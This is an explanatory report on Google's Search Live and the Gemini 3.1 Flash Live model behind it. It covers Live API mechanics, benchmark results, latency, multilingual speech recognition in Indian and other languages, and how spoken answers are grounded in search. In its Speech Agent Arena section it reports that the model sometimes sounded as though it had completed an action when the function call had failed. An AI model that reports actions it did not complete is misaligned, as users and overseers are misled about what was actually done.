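Google documents the steps of a conversation for the Live API. Search Live used the same model, but Google may have configured the model differently there.

The app records sound as 16,000 measurements per second and sends them to Google's servers in small chunks. Google recommends chunks of 50 to 100 milliseconds for apps built with ADK, its toolkit for building AI agents. A 100-millisecond chunk is 3,200 bytes. The app sends each chunk immediately, and the model processes the sound continuously while the user is still talking.

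The model works on tokens, the small units into which AI models divide text, sound and pictures. Each second of audio becomes a fixed number of tokens. For earlier Live API models, that number was 25, according to Google's cloud documentation. At that rate, each token would cover 40 milliseconds of sound, much less than a typical syllable.

The Live API then has to detect when the user has finished speaking. By default, it waits for about 800 milliseconds of silence, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. Google recommends a wait of 500 to 800 milliseconds. If the wait is much shorter, the system treats a pause for breath as the end of the question and splits one sentence into fragments, which makes the answers worse. A wait of two seconds or more makes every reply feel slow.

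No fixed length of silence works for every question. Someone reading a serial number off the back of a washing machine may stop for a second to wipe away dust, and the model may start answering after receiving only half the number. A longer wait would prevent this but delay the answer to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" Developers can shorten the delay by having the phone detect the end of speech and signal it to the server. Google controls both the app and the server for Search Live, so it could do the same there, but it has not described how Search Live detects the end of a question.

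The system can also miss the start of a question, because it takes a moment to detect a voice. The Live API therefore includes a little of the sound from just before detection. If a developer sets this amount to zero, the model may miss the first syllable.

After the user's turn ends, the model may reason before it answers. Developers can set the thinking level to minimal, low, medium or high. The default is minimal, which gives the shortest delay.

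When Gemini 3.1 Flash Live needs outside information, it makes a function call, which is a request to another program. It cannot speak while it waits for the result, so a slow web search would delay the whole answer. Search Live may therefore take longer to respond than the model does in tests that need no search.

The model generates its reply as audio and sends it in chunks, so the app can start playing it before the model finishes. A long answer can therefore start as quickly as a short one.

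All audio from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live carries SynthID, a watermark that people cannot hear but software can detect, according to Wu and Ding. This should include the answers in Search Live. The watermark could be used to identify a recorded answer that someone posted and passed off as a human expert speaking. It cannot be used to identify a transcript, because the mark is in the sound, and it does not show whether the answer is true. Wu and Ding called detection reliable but published no error rates with the claim.

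### Interruptions, murmurs and other voices

The Live API keeps checking for the user's voice while the model is speaking. When it detects the user's voice, it cancels the rest of the answer and any unfinished function calls, and the app has to stop playing the audio it has already received.

When a user interrupts, the conversation history keeps only the part of the answer that the server had already sent. The server can send sound faster than the phone plays it, so this part may include words the user never heard. Suppose a user interrupts a set of instructions after hearing step three, when step four has already reached the phone. If they then say "Go on", the model may continue with step five.

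People also say things like "mm-hmm" while listening, without meaning to interrupt. To test how models handle such moments, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses part of the Full Duplex Bench benchmark. The company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* lists the four behaviours tested: staying silent during a pause, replying when the user has finished, responding to a real interruption and continuing to speak when the user murmurs agreement.

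Gemini 3.1 Flash Live improved greatly on its predecessor here but still had clear weaknesses. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in late November 2026, it handled 72.3% of the tested moments correctly at minimal thinking and 74.3% at high. Its predecessor, the December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, scored 44.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 95.7%.

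The model may also respond to speech that isn't meant for it. In *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) wrote that the model was better at separating relevant speech from background sounds such as traffic or television, but they did not publish measurements. The model did not yet support proactive audio, a Live API option that lets a model stay silent when the input is irrelevant. If a friend in the same room asked, "Have you seen my keys?", the model might try to answer unless the user had muted the microphone.

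### One picture per second

The Live API takes video as separate still images. The app sends at most one per second, and the model receives them together with the audio.

One picture per second is enough for a shelf bracket or a plant with yellow leaves, but too slow for many things that move or blink. If a router's warning light blinks once a second, it may be on in every picture or off in every one, in which case the model can't detect the blinking. A user who asks "Is this light normal?" without mentioning that it is blinking may get the wrong answer.

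Gemini 3.1 Flash Live includes every picture the app sends in the conversation, whereas its predecessor by default used only those from periods of activity, such as speech. The new model could therefore, in principle, answer "What did I just knock over?" using pictures from before the user spoke. But a camera left running adds tokens, which developers pay for, even when nobody is talking. Google suggested that developers avoid this extra cost by sending pictures only during audio activity.

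Google has confirmed the name of the model and the use of native audio in Search Live. It has not said how many pictures per second Search Live uses, how long it waits in silence, or how long a session can last.

### The model card and the length of a conversation

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is the model card, a short document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the model's basic properties and test results. The laboratory built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, although the name suggests a relative of the smaller Flash models. The card does not explain how the laboratory derived one from the other, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and known limitations.

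The safety assessment also relies on tests of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind found that Pro did not reach the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, and concluded that the weaker speech model was unlikely to reach them either. That is reasonable for dangers that grow with general ability, but it is less reassuring about risks specific to speech, such as a convincing voice making a false answer more believable.

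Gemini 3.1 Flash Live accepts text, sound, pictures and video, and produces sound and text. Its context window, the material it can take into account at once, holds 128K (131,072) tokens, and it can produce up to 64K tokens of output. Its training data ends in January 2025, fourteen months before the launch, so it needs a web search for information about anything more recent.

Google's cloud documentation for earlier Live API models gave rates of 25 tokens per second for sound and 258 per second for video. If the same rates apply to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, its 131,072-token context window would hold about 87 minutes of speech by the user and the model together. With the camera on, each second would use 283 tokens, and the window would fill up in less than eight minutes.

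Both results are rough upper limits, because instructions and search results take up space too. The video figure also depends on picture quality, since developers can choose a lower resolution that uses fewer tokens per picture. Halving the tokens per picture would extend a conversation with the camera on to about 14 minutes.

In the Live API, a time limit applies well before the window is full. Google caps a session at 15 minutes with sound only and two minutes with video, unless the developer uses one of several techniques to extend it. At the rates above, 15 minutes of continuous speech would use about a sixth of the window.

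Wu and Ding wrote that Gemini Live could follow a conversation for twice as long with the new model as with the previous one, but they did not claim this for Search Live. If Search Live drops the oldest material in a long session, the user might notice only when a follow-up question refers to something from the beginning.

### What the tests measured

Google published results from three tests at the launch. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) lists them by thinking level, alongside the results for the predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio.

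| Test | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | Predecessor, compared with high | Predecessor, compared with minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% | 69% |
| Audio MultiChallenge | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | 90.8% | Not published | 71.5% | Not published |

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 recordings of spoken reasoning questions, read by 23 synthetic voices, according to Artificial Analysis, which created the test and ran it for this comparison. The model card incorrectly describes it as pairing clips of speech and natural sounds with written questions to measure skills such as recognising sounds and identifying accents. None of the test's categories covers natural sounds or accents.

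The test has 250 questions in each of four categories. In one, the model decides whether an argument is logically valid. In another, it follows a series of steps and turns and works out whether they lead back to the start. In the third, it counts objects in a spoken list, and in the fourth, it works out whether someone is telling the truth from what other people say about each other. The test does not measure accent identification, although the card could lead a reader to think the model identifies accents 96% of the time. The chart on the same card correctly labels the test "Speech Reasoning".

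Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about 375 of their 750 questions right. This makes the score of 70.5% at minimal thinking less impressive than it looks, though it is still well above chance. The score is also only 1.5 percentage points higher than the predecessor's comparable score. Most of the new model's advantage in this test appears only when it has time to reason.

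Audio MultiChallenge, a test run by Scale AI, is closer to an ordinary conversation. The model has to follow instructions over several turns, remember what the user said earlier, avoid contradicting itself and cope with people who correct themselves mid-sentence. For example, a user might ask for a recipe for six people, say "no, eight, my parents are coming", and ask about quantities several turns later.

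Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led the models in Google's chart with 36.1%, just ahead of GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 34.7%, but it still failed almost two-thirds of the test. Google ended the chart's scale at 40%, as stated in a footnote, which makes the bars look taller than they would on a full scale. Audio models not built for live conversation could score over 50%, according to a press report quoted in Briefly's *The debut of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. Having to answer quickly therefore probably explains part of the low score.

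Google ran ComplexFuncBench Audio itself and compared the new model only with its own earlier models. The original benchmark consists of written requests about travel bookings that need several function calls, each depending on the last. Google turned these requests into synthetic speech. The rise from 71.5% to 90.8% suggests that the model became much better at using outside tools. But the test does not include the background noise of a real phone call, and Google published no result with thinking set to minimal.

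### Speed against accuracy

A higher thinking level improves the model's score on Big Bench Audio but delays its answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*, citing measurements by Artificial Analysis, reported that at launch the model took 2.98 seconds to begin speaking at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal. Moving from minimal to high thinking reduced wrong answers from 295 to 41 out of 1,000.

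Whether the extra seconds of reasoning are worthwhile depends on the question. Someone who asks which of two train tickets is cheaper after a railcard discount would probably rather wait than get the wrong answer. The reasoning adds little when the question is how to say "thank you" in Portuguese, and three seconds of silence may make users think the phone did not pick up what they said.

Google presented the model as faster than its predecessor, but measurements on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard support this only with more thinking. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio took 3.87 seconds to start responding, compared with 2.99 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high thinking setting. Without thinking, the older model started after 0.63 seconds, a third of a second sooner than the new one at its minimal setting. Wu and Ding's statement that Gemini Live had become faster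 may still be right, since the app could have used other settings.

*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes another Artificial Analysis test, in which paid participants carried out the same task with two models, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they preferred. Some tasks only required the model to give information, such as a swimming pool's opening hours, while others required it to make the correct function call, for example to order a takeaway meal.

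Participants' favorite model was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to minimal thinking. In August 2026, its Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 1,046. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which anchors the scale, had 1,000. This modest lead means that people would choose the Google model over GPT-Realtime-1.5 about 57% of the time.

The same model completed only 74.6% of the tasks that required an action. A cascade from ElevenLabs completed 90.5%, although participants rated it lower, at 937. The two systems differ in much more than their design, so this does not prove that cascades are more reliable. But it does show that a voice system can't be judged by how pleasant it is to talk to alone. Artificial Analysis noted that in some conversations the model sounded as though it had completed the action when the function call had failed.

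More thinking did not help in this experiment. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live completed 71.8% of the tasks at high thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives a range of 66.4% to 76.7% for high thinking and 69.4% to 79.2% for minimal thinking, so the difference between the two settings may be due to chance. Ordering a pizza requires careful listening and a correct function call, but probably little of the logic that Big Bench Audio tests.

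Search Live seems more likely to use minimal or low thinking. Minimal is the default in the Live API, and a three-second pause before every answer would be too slow for a feature meant for quick spoken questions. If Google chose minimal, the published score of 95.9% is a poor guide to Search Live's performance, and 70.5% is a better one. Google could also have used different levels for different questions, or a version of the model adapted to Search.

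### How fast "real-time" is

Google describes the model's conversations as real-time. In engineering, a real-time system responds before a deadline that depends on the task. In a conversation, the reply has to come before the user wonders whether anyone is there. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the desirable delay at under 500 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took about one second at minimal thinking and about three seconds at high.

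The word can also mean that a system processes input as it arrives. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live does process sound while the user is talking, but it waits for its turn to speak. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a later translation model that speaks continuously, a few seconds behind the person it is translating. Waiting makes more sense for a search question, because the last word can change the answer. For example, "Which mushrooms can I eat" needs a different reply if the sentence ends with "raw".

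In September 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Live, which later ran Search Live. It came with an Extended Thinking variant, which reasons in the background while it talks and gives the user progress updates, as Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* explains. The table shows the Artificial Analysis leaderboard results in late November 2026. The March model's scores are slightly higher than at launch, probably because Artificial Analysis changed its grading in May to recognise correct answers more reliably.

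| Model | Big Bench Audio | Seconds to first audio | Full Duplex Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 0.96 | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 2.99 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 1.18 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 97.7% | 1.35 | 91.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Live mostly removed the trade-off between speed and accuracy on this test. It started speaking about a fifth of a second later than the March model at minimal thinking but made fewer than a third as many errors. It also completed 93.2% of the tasks in the arena experiment. Participants rated it 1,083, about the same as the March model at minimal thinking, which was rated 1,092. Extended Thinking reasoned more accurately but was rated 960, so people may not enjoy a running commentary on the model's progress.

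Gemini 4 Live followed on 2 December 2026. Google put its time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the figure for Gemini 3.8 Live (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Of the Google models that have run Search Live since December 2025, it is the first with a published delay below 0.5 seconds.

However, a short time to first audio does not always mean a fast answer. The measurement stops at the first sound of any kind, so an opening phrase such as "Let me check that" would count. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute, that phrase takes 1.6 seconds. If Gemini 4 Live opened a reply this way, the user would wait about two seconds for the first useful word, even with a measured delay of 0.39 seconds.

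Such phrases can still be useful. People say similar things when they need a moment to think, which immediately shows the listener that they know it is their turn to speak. But 0.39 seconds is the time until the silence ends, and someone who wants to know whether to turn off the gas cares more about the time until the answer.

The published delay probably also leaves out the time the system needs to detect that the user has finished speaking. The Live API waits 800 milliseconds by default, twice Gemini 4 Live's entire published delay, so the measurement cannot include that wait. If an app kept this default with Gemini 4 Live, the user would hear nothing for about 1.2 seconds after their last word. With the March model at minimal thinking, the silence could last almost 1.8 seconds.

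Google also reported that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on τ-Voice, which tests models on simulated customer service calls for airlines, shops and telephone companies. McNeal called this an improvement of about 14% on the previous model. The comparison must be with Extended Thinking, which scored 68.6% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, because the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Live scored only 30.1%. The speed comparison, however, is with the ordinary version.

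Developers can adjust the thinking level of Gemini 4 Live, and Schwartz quotes Google as saying that an optional high level improves multi-step reasoning. The 0.39-second delay and the 79.6% score may therefore come from different settings. Google has again not published which level it uses in Search Live. It expected the rollout of the new version there to take several weeks.

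## What multilingual support means in Search Live

Google has offered Search Live in about 96 spoken languages since March 2026 but has not published results showing how well it works in each one. Independent tests of related Gemini models showed large differences between languages. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of about 8% in Hindi and 28% in Telugu.

### Four meanings of "multilingual"

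"Multilingual" can simply mean that Google lists a language as supported. It can also mean that the model understands speech in that language accurately, or that its replies sound natural and are correct. Or it can mean that people can switch languages partway through a conversation without changing a setting.

A product can manage one of these and fail at another. For example, everyday spoken Tamil differs a great deal from formal written Tamil, so a model that learned mostly from text might understand a question perfectly but answer too formally for conversation.

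In *Search Live is expanding globally*, Google called the new model "inherently multilingual" and wrote that people could now speak with Search in their preferred language. Google did not define "inherently multilingual", but it probably means that one model handles all the languages. The term does not indicate how well the model handles a particular language, such as Zulu or Welsh.

| Meaning | Google's claim | Results Google published |
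|---|---|---|
| The language is on the list | Search Live works in every AI Mode language | None needed, since anyone can check the list |
| Accurate understanding | People can speak in their preferred language | None by language |
| Natural and correct replies | Conversations are more natural than before | None by language |
| Changing language without a setting | The models for developers choose the language automatically | None |

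Google DeepMind gave no results by language in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. One of the three tests on the card, Audio MultiChallenge, uses conversations recorded in English, so the model's score doesn't measure its performance in other languages.

### How many languages there are

Fortin and Schaeff wrote at the launch that the model supported more than 90 languages. Li's *Search Live rolling out globally* applied that figure to Search Live, while TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered conversational Search Live tool is going global* put the number at 98.

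The higher figure matches the number of entries on AI Mode's language list, which was 98 in both February and June 2026. But Google lists Chinese twice, for simplified and traditional characters, and Serbian twice, for its two alphabets. These differences exist only in writing, so the list has 96 distinct languages.

Around the launch, Google's list for the Live API had 97 languages, which were AI Mode's 96 plus Assamese. A later version has 99 entries, but only because Google split Chinese by script and Portuguese into its Brazilian and European forms. "More than 90" is therefore correct by any of these counts, and 96 is the best figure for Search Live.

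Even the figure of 96 languages depends on what counts as a separate language. The list has separate entries for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers understand one another easily, but only one for Arabic, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to follow each other's everyday speech.

Google's entries for Chinese distinguish only the scripts, not Mandarin and Cantonese, which sound very different. A Cantonese speaker in Hong Kong therefore cannot tell from the list whether Search Live will understand them. It probably will to some extent. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives error rates in Cantonese of 6.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.2% for Alibaba's own model.

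The lists also leave out regional accents, which affect how natural a reply sounds. An earlier Live API guide, for the Gemini 2.5 models, listed Canadian French, European Spanish, British English and Australian English separately, and marked all four as unavailable with native audio. The list from around the March launch has one entry each for French, Spanish and English. A user in Montreal can therefore speak French to Search Live but may hear a reply in a Parisian accent.

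### Search Live in the languages of India

On 27 March 2026, Google announced that people in India could now ask Search Live questions in Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu "and more". Search Live in India had previously supported only English and Hindi.

Google did not name the other languages, but AI Mode's list also includes Punjabi, Nepali and Sindhi. With these, Search Live covers English and 13 of the 22 languages that the Indian constitution lists for official recognition. It does not cover Assamese, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit or Santali. Some of these have few speakers, but Maithili has more than 13 million.

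The delay between typed searches in AI Mode and spoken ones in Search Live varied by language. Google announced AI Mode in Tamil, Telugu and five other Indian languages in October, so their speakers waited more than five months for Search Live. Gujarati and Odia probably joined AI Mode in February 2026, when Google added a large group of languages. If so, their speakers waited only about five weeks.

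### How word error rate works

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a model's transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

Suppose someone asks, "How long should I boil the small potatoes?" and the model transcribes it as "How long should I I boil small tomatoes?" It added an "I", left out "the" and replaced "potatoes" with "tomatoes". These are three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%.

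Only one of those errors would spoil the answer. If "tomatoes" had been the model's only mistake, the rate would have been 12.5%, but the user would still have received cooking times for the wrong vegetable. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add more words than the speaker said. For languages usually written without spaces between words, such as Thai, researchers often count characters instead.

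Spelling makes transcripts particularly hard to score in India, because people mix English words such as "mobile" into Hindi and spell them in several ways in the Hindi script. If researchers accept only one spelling, they count some correct transcripts as wrong.

Word error rate is also only an indirect measure for Search Live. Because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live uses native audio, it might misspell a word in a transcript and still answer correctly. But a model that cannot transcribe most of a question has probably not understood it either.

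### Tests in Indian languages

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition on 536 hours of unscripted conversations in 15 Indian languages. The 36,691 speakers recorded themselves on their own devices, often cheap smartphones with poor connections. The researchers chose recordings from 139 regional groups in proportion to population, and accepted several spellings of a word where people use more than one.

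They tested 14 systems, including Gemini 3 Flash and the slower Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Google based Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The table shows their results for Hindi and the nine languages Google named in March. The last column shows whether Google's cloud documentation listed the language for Search Live's previous speech model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio.

| Language | Error rate, Gemini 3 Pro | Error rate, Gemini 3 Flash | Listed for the previous speech model |
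|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.0% | 8.3% | Yes |
| Bengali | 8.5% | 12.6% | Yes |
| Urdu | 9.1% | 11.9% | No |
| Marathi | 10.7% | 16.0% | Yes |
| Tamil | 15.7% | 19.9% | Yes |
| Gujarati | 15.8% | 22.5% | No |
| Kannada | 19.9% | 22.2% | No |
| Odia | 20.9% | 26.1% | No |
| Malayalam | 21.7% | 27.1% | No |
| Telugu | 21.9% | 27.9% | Yes |

Bhogale and colleagues describe a 20% error rate as a common threshold for practical use. Gemini 3 Flash exceeded it in five of the nine newer languages and Gemini 3 Pro in three. But the test was difficult for all the systems. Sarvam Audio, the best overall, had an error rate of 18.2% in Telugu, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe reached 295.9% in Gujarati, or almost three errors for every word spoken.

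Google's list of supported languages is a poor guide to accuracy. Google listed Telugu but not Urdu for its previous speech model, yet both newer Gemini models did far better in Urdu than in Telugu. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to suggest acceptable spellings, which may have helped the Gemini models slightly.

Recording quality affected accuracy almost as much as language did. Gemini 3 Pro's average error rate rose from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the recordings to 23.4% on the worst. Gemini 3 Flash also did much worse on short utterances, which give a model less context. This matters for Search Live because a follow-up question may be only three words long.

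Error rates also varied by place, from about 4% in Nainital in the north to 44% in Mannarakkat in the south, averaged over four systems. They could be even higher for people who had moved away from their home region. In Tamil Nadu, even the better systems had error rates of 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India.

Hindi also has the lowest error rate in other studies, but the exact order of the other languages differs. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) averaged results from several collections of recordings and found that Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 14.5% in Hindi and 32.9% in Kannada. It did better in Gujarati (19.1%) than in Bengali (24.7%), the reverse of the result in *Voice of India*, so the type of recording can matter more than the difference between two languages. The error rate in Konkani was 80.9%, which is based on only 11 minutes of audio but suggests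 Google has good reason to leave Konkani off its list for now.

Specialist vocabulary makes recognition harder. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on conversations about farming. The model's error rate was 18.5% in Hindi, 37.8% in Odia and 37.9% in Telugu, counting only the best-matching speaker in each recording. Without selecting that speaker, even the Hindi rate was 53.5%. A farmer who asks about a diseased crop while a neighbour is talking might therefore get a poor answer.

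### Tests in other languages

Hardly any of this research concerns the model behind Search Live, and none of it tests Search Live itself. The closest study, *τ-Multilingual* (2026), tested the version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live offered to developers at its minimal and high thinking settings, along with models from OpenAI and xAI. Simulated callers asked for help with 150 customer service tasks in each of six languages. The callers had synthetic voices, so the results are an imperfect guide to how well the model understands a person on a poor connection.

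The other studies used Gemini models related to the one in Search Live, but these may perform differently. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech* is especially relevant because it tests follow-up questions. Researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba translated 354 conversations from Audio MultiChallenge into nine languages. They gave each model the same conversations as text and as speech, and measured the share of conversations in which the model's reply met every requirement.

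*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in an average of 63.0% of conversations in text and 54.4% in speech. The success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points in English, but by 14.7 in Chinese, 11.9 in Japanese and 11.6 in Thai. Chinese was the model's best language in text, slightly ahead of English, but its second worst in speech. A model's performance in written Chinese therefore does not reliably predict how well it will handle a spoken conversation.

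To find the cause, the researchers then replaced some of the speech with Gemini's own transcripts. Replacing the earlier questions helped more than replacing the latest one. So the model could often transcribe what the user had said earlier, but had trouble using it later when it was still audio. For example, if someone mentioned a nut allergy at the start of a conversation in Chinese and asked for a dessert recipe several questions later, the model might suggest an almond cake even though it had recognised the word "allergy".

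This explanation is uncertain because the researchers replaced several earlier questions but only one current question. The comparison between languages is also not quite equal, because the English conversations used human recordings and the others used synthetic speech. The best model in the test, Qwen3.8 Omni, comes from Alibaba rather than Google, but its loss of less than one point shows that a large loss from text to speech is avoidable.

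*PolySpeech-100* (2026) reports more encouraging results for less widely spoken languages. It tested speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.3% overall and 84.6% in languages with little training data, almost the same as in major languages. These scores are compatible with the high word error rates in Telugu and Odia because the tests measure different abilities. A listener who misses one word in four can often still work out what a sentence is about.

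That won't help when the missed word is the name of a medicine. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech in Southeast Asia, found Gemini 2.5 Flash the best overall at transcription, but no model got its error rate below 25% in Tamil or Burmese, which are both on AI Mode's language list.

A good conversation also depends on timing. In Hindi, a listener may murmur "haan" or "achchha" where an English speaker would say "mm-hmm", and a model should keep talking through both. *IndicFDB* (2026) tests this with 12,350 samples in Indian English and nine other languages spoken in India. It explains that translating an English test is not enough, because the tools for measuring exactly when each word begins work better for some Indian languages than for others.

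### Accents

Google lists English as one language, but English accents vary widely. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) measured how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed Indian, American and British speakers. Accent made little difference in quiet conditions, where the error rate from audio alone was 7.2% for Indian speakers, 6.7% for Americans and 8.8% for Britons.

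With other people talking in the background, it rose to 43.1% for the Indian speakers, 34.3% for the British and 27.3% for the Americans. The margins of error are wide, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But using Search Live at a railway station could be very different from testing it at home, and an Indian speaker may notice the difference more than an American.

Google has not said whether Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's improved handling of background noise was equal for all accents.

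### Changing language in the middle of a conversation

Many people switch languages without thinking about it. Someone in Delhi may ask a question in Hindi, use the English word for a phone part, and then ask the next question in English. Linguists call this code-switching.

The ability to follow such changes predates March 2026. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* had already promised that users of the earlier model could speak several languages without configuring anything. Xu and Sainath quoted a satisfied customer, the co-founder of Newo.ai, as saying that the company's AI receptionists could switch languages mid-conversation, but they gave no measurements to support this opinion.

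In the Live API, native audio models choose the language themselves, and developers cannot set a language code. This suits bilingual speakers but leaves no simple way to correct a wrong choice. Developers can add written instructions. In its documentation for the earlier model, Google suggested telling it to "respond unmistakably in the speaker's language", which suggests that the model did not always do so.

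Even a person can find it hard to tell which language someone is speaking. "What is your name?" sounds the same in everyday Hindi and Urdu, but a transcript needs a different script for each. The user's language settings might help, but they can mislead. *Are you speaking my languages* (2026) gives the example of a person whose settings list only English but who slips into Hindi. A system that relied on the settings would wrongly treat the Hindi as a mistake. If someone lists both French and Spanish, the same system would not detect when it had mistaken one for the other.

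*CS3-Bench* (2025) tested speech models on questions that were mostly in Mandarin with some English words, and every model did significantly worse than on questions in a single language. But *GlobeAudio* (2026) found that several models understood Singlish, the mixed colloquial English of Singapore, as well as or better than standard English. This is probably because Singlish is still mainly English. A Hindi sentence with a few English words may be closer to the Mandarin case, though neither study tested that.

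Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warns of this problem in a later speech model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, whose language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches. The warning may well apply to Search Live, since both have to identify a language from its sound. Someone who gets a reply in the wrong language can ask Search Live to continue in the right one.

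### Did the new model enable the expansion?

Google wrote in its announcement that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live "enabled" the worldwide expansion, and Google DeepMind gave the model's multilingual ability as the reason. The argument seems to be that Search Live needs a speech model that handles the user's language, and that the new model, unlike the old one, handles enough languages for a worldwide expansion.

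Search Live needs a model that can handle the language, but it did not need Gemini 3.1 Flash Live to expand beyond English. Google launched Search Live in Hindi in October 2025, five months before that model was released and two months before native audio first reached Search Live.

Google's cloud documentation for the older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, lists 23 languages (24 entries, two of them for English), including German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. All 23 are also on AI Mode's list. They include Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, which are among the nine Indian languages that Google named in March. The claim that the older model handled too few languages is therefore only partly right. According to this documentation, Google could have used it to offer Search Live in Tokyo, Berlin or Chennai.

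For the other 73 languages, Google's case is much stronger. Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Urdu were missing from the older list. Google offered Gujarati, Kannada and Malayalam to developers through Live API models without native audio, so it had another way to support those three, but using it would have meant running Search Live on two kinds of model at once.

On paper, the new model handles enough languages, since all 96 AI Mode languages are on the Live API list from around the launch. The two lists match so closely that Google likely planned them together. But Google has published nothing that shows whether the model handles Odia or Wolof well enough for a useful conversation.

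The tests in Japan in early March don't show whether Search Live needed the new model to work in Japanese, because Google did not say which model those users had. If they had the older one, the tests would show that the new model wasn't necessary. But Google may have been trying out the new model before the launch.

The new model therefore probably made it possible to launch in all of AI Mode's languages at once, but it does not explain why speakers of Japanese or German had to wait until March. Google may have wanted a single worldwide launch, better quality first, or more server capacity. After the launch, both the speech model and AI Mode limited which languages Search Live could offer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live supports Assamese, for example, but Search Live did not offer it because AI Mode did not.

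## Where spoken answers come from and how far they can be trusted

Search Live looks for web pages about a question and uses them in its answer, but the answer can still be wrong. The closest published test, by Common Sense Media, used typed questions in AI Mode. AI Mode was right 90% to 100% of the time on questions with known answers, such as who holds an office, but fully accurate only about 75% of the time on news a few days old. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of Search Live itself.

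### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Grounding means basing an answer on documents retrieved for the question, rather than only on what the model learned in training. According to Google's guide for website owners, Search's ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages, and its AI systems use specific information from those pages to write an answer with links.

Query fan-out helps determine which pages the system finds. In the guide's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model writes related searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google has only partly described what would happen if someone asked Search Live the same question aloud.

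The speech model takes in sound directly, but web search takes text, so the system must turn the spoken question into text queries. Google has not described how Search Live does this. It probably uses a function call, as developers' apps do.

The parallel searches are better documented, because Ma confirmed that Search Live uses AI Mode's query fan-out. Google said in 2025 that AI Mode uses web pages and Google's own data, including its Knowledge Graph (a database of facts) and product listings. If Search Live does the same, the price of a weedkiller may come from a product listing rather than a web page.

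It is unclear whether the speech model composes the reply from the search results itself or a text model writes an answer for it to read out or shorten. Ma's description of a custom Gemini with voice capabilities fits both designs. If a text model writes the answer, tests of typed AI Mode would be a good guide to Search Live, apart from errors in recognizing speech or shortening the answer. Otherwise, those tests would mainly show how good the searches are.

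Search Engine Roundtable's *Live Search Being Tested In The Google Search App* reports that the first public version of Search Live showed its sources as a scrollable row of cards on the screen and could ask a question to clarify what the user wanted. In 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported an interview in which Robby Stein, a vice president at Google Search, said that Google adds link cards for the most trusted sources that match the fan-out searches. A card that matches one of these searches may not support every sentence of the answer. For example, a gardener might hear advice about herbicides and pets, then open a card that covers only herbicides.

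### Where errors can enter

The table follows the gardener, who has now bought a weedkiller and is asking how to use it.

| Source of the error | Example | What the gardener would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | The model takes "fifteen millilitres" for "fifty" | A sensible answer to a different question |
| Misread camera picture | The model confuses two products with similar labels | Nothing, unless the answer names the product |
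| Poor source | A forum post gives the wrong dilution | Nothing in the voice, but the links may show that the source is a forum |
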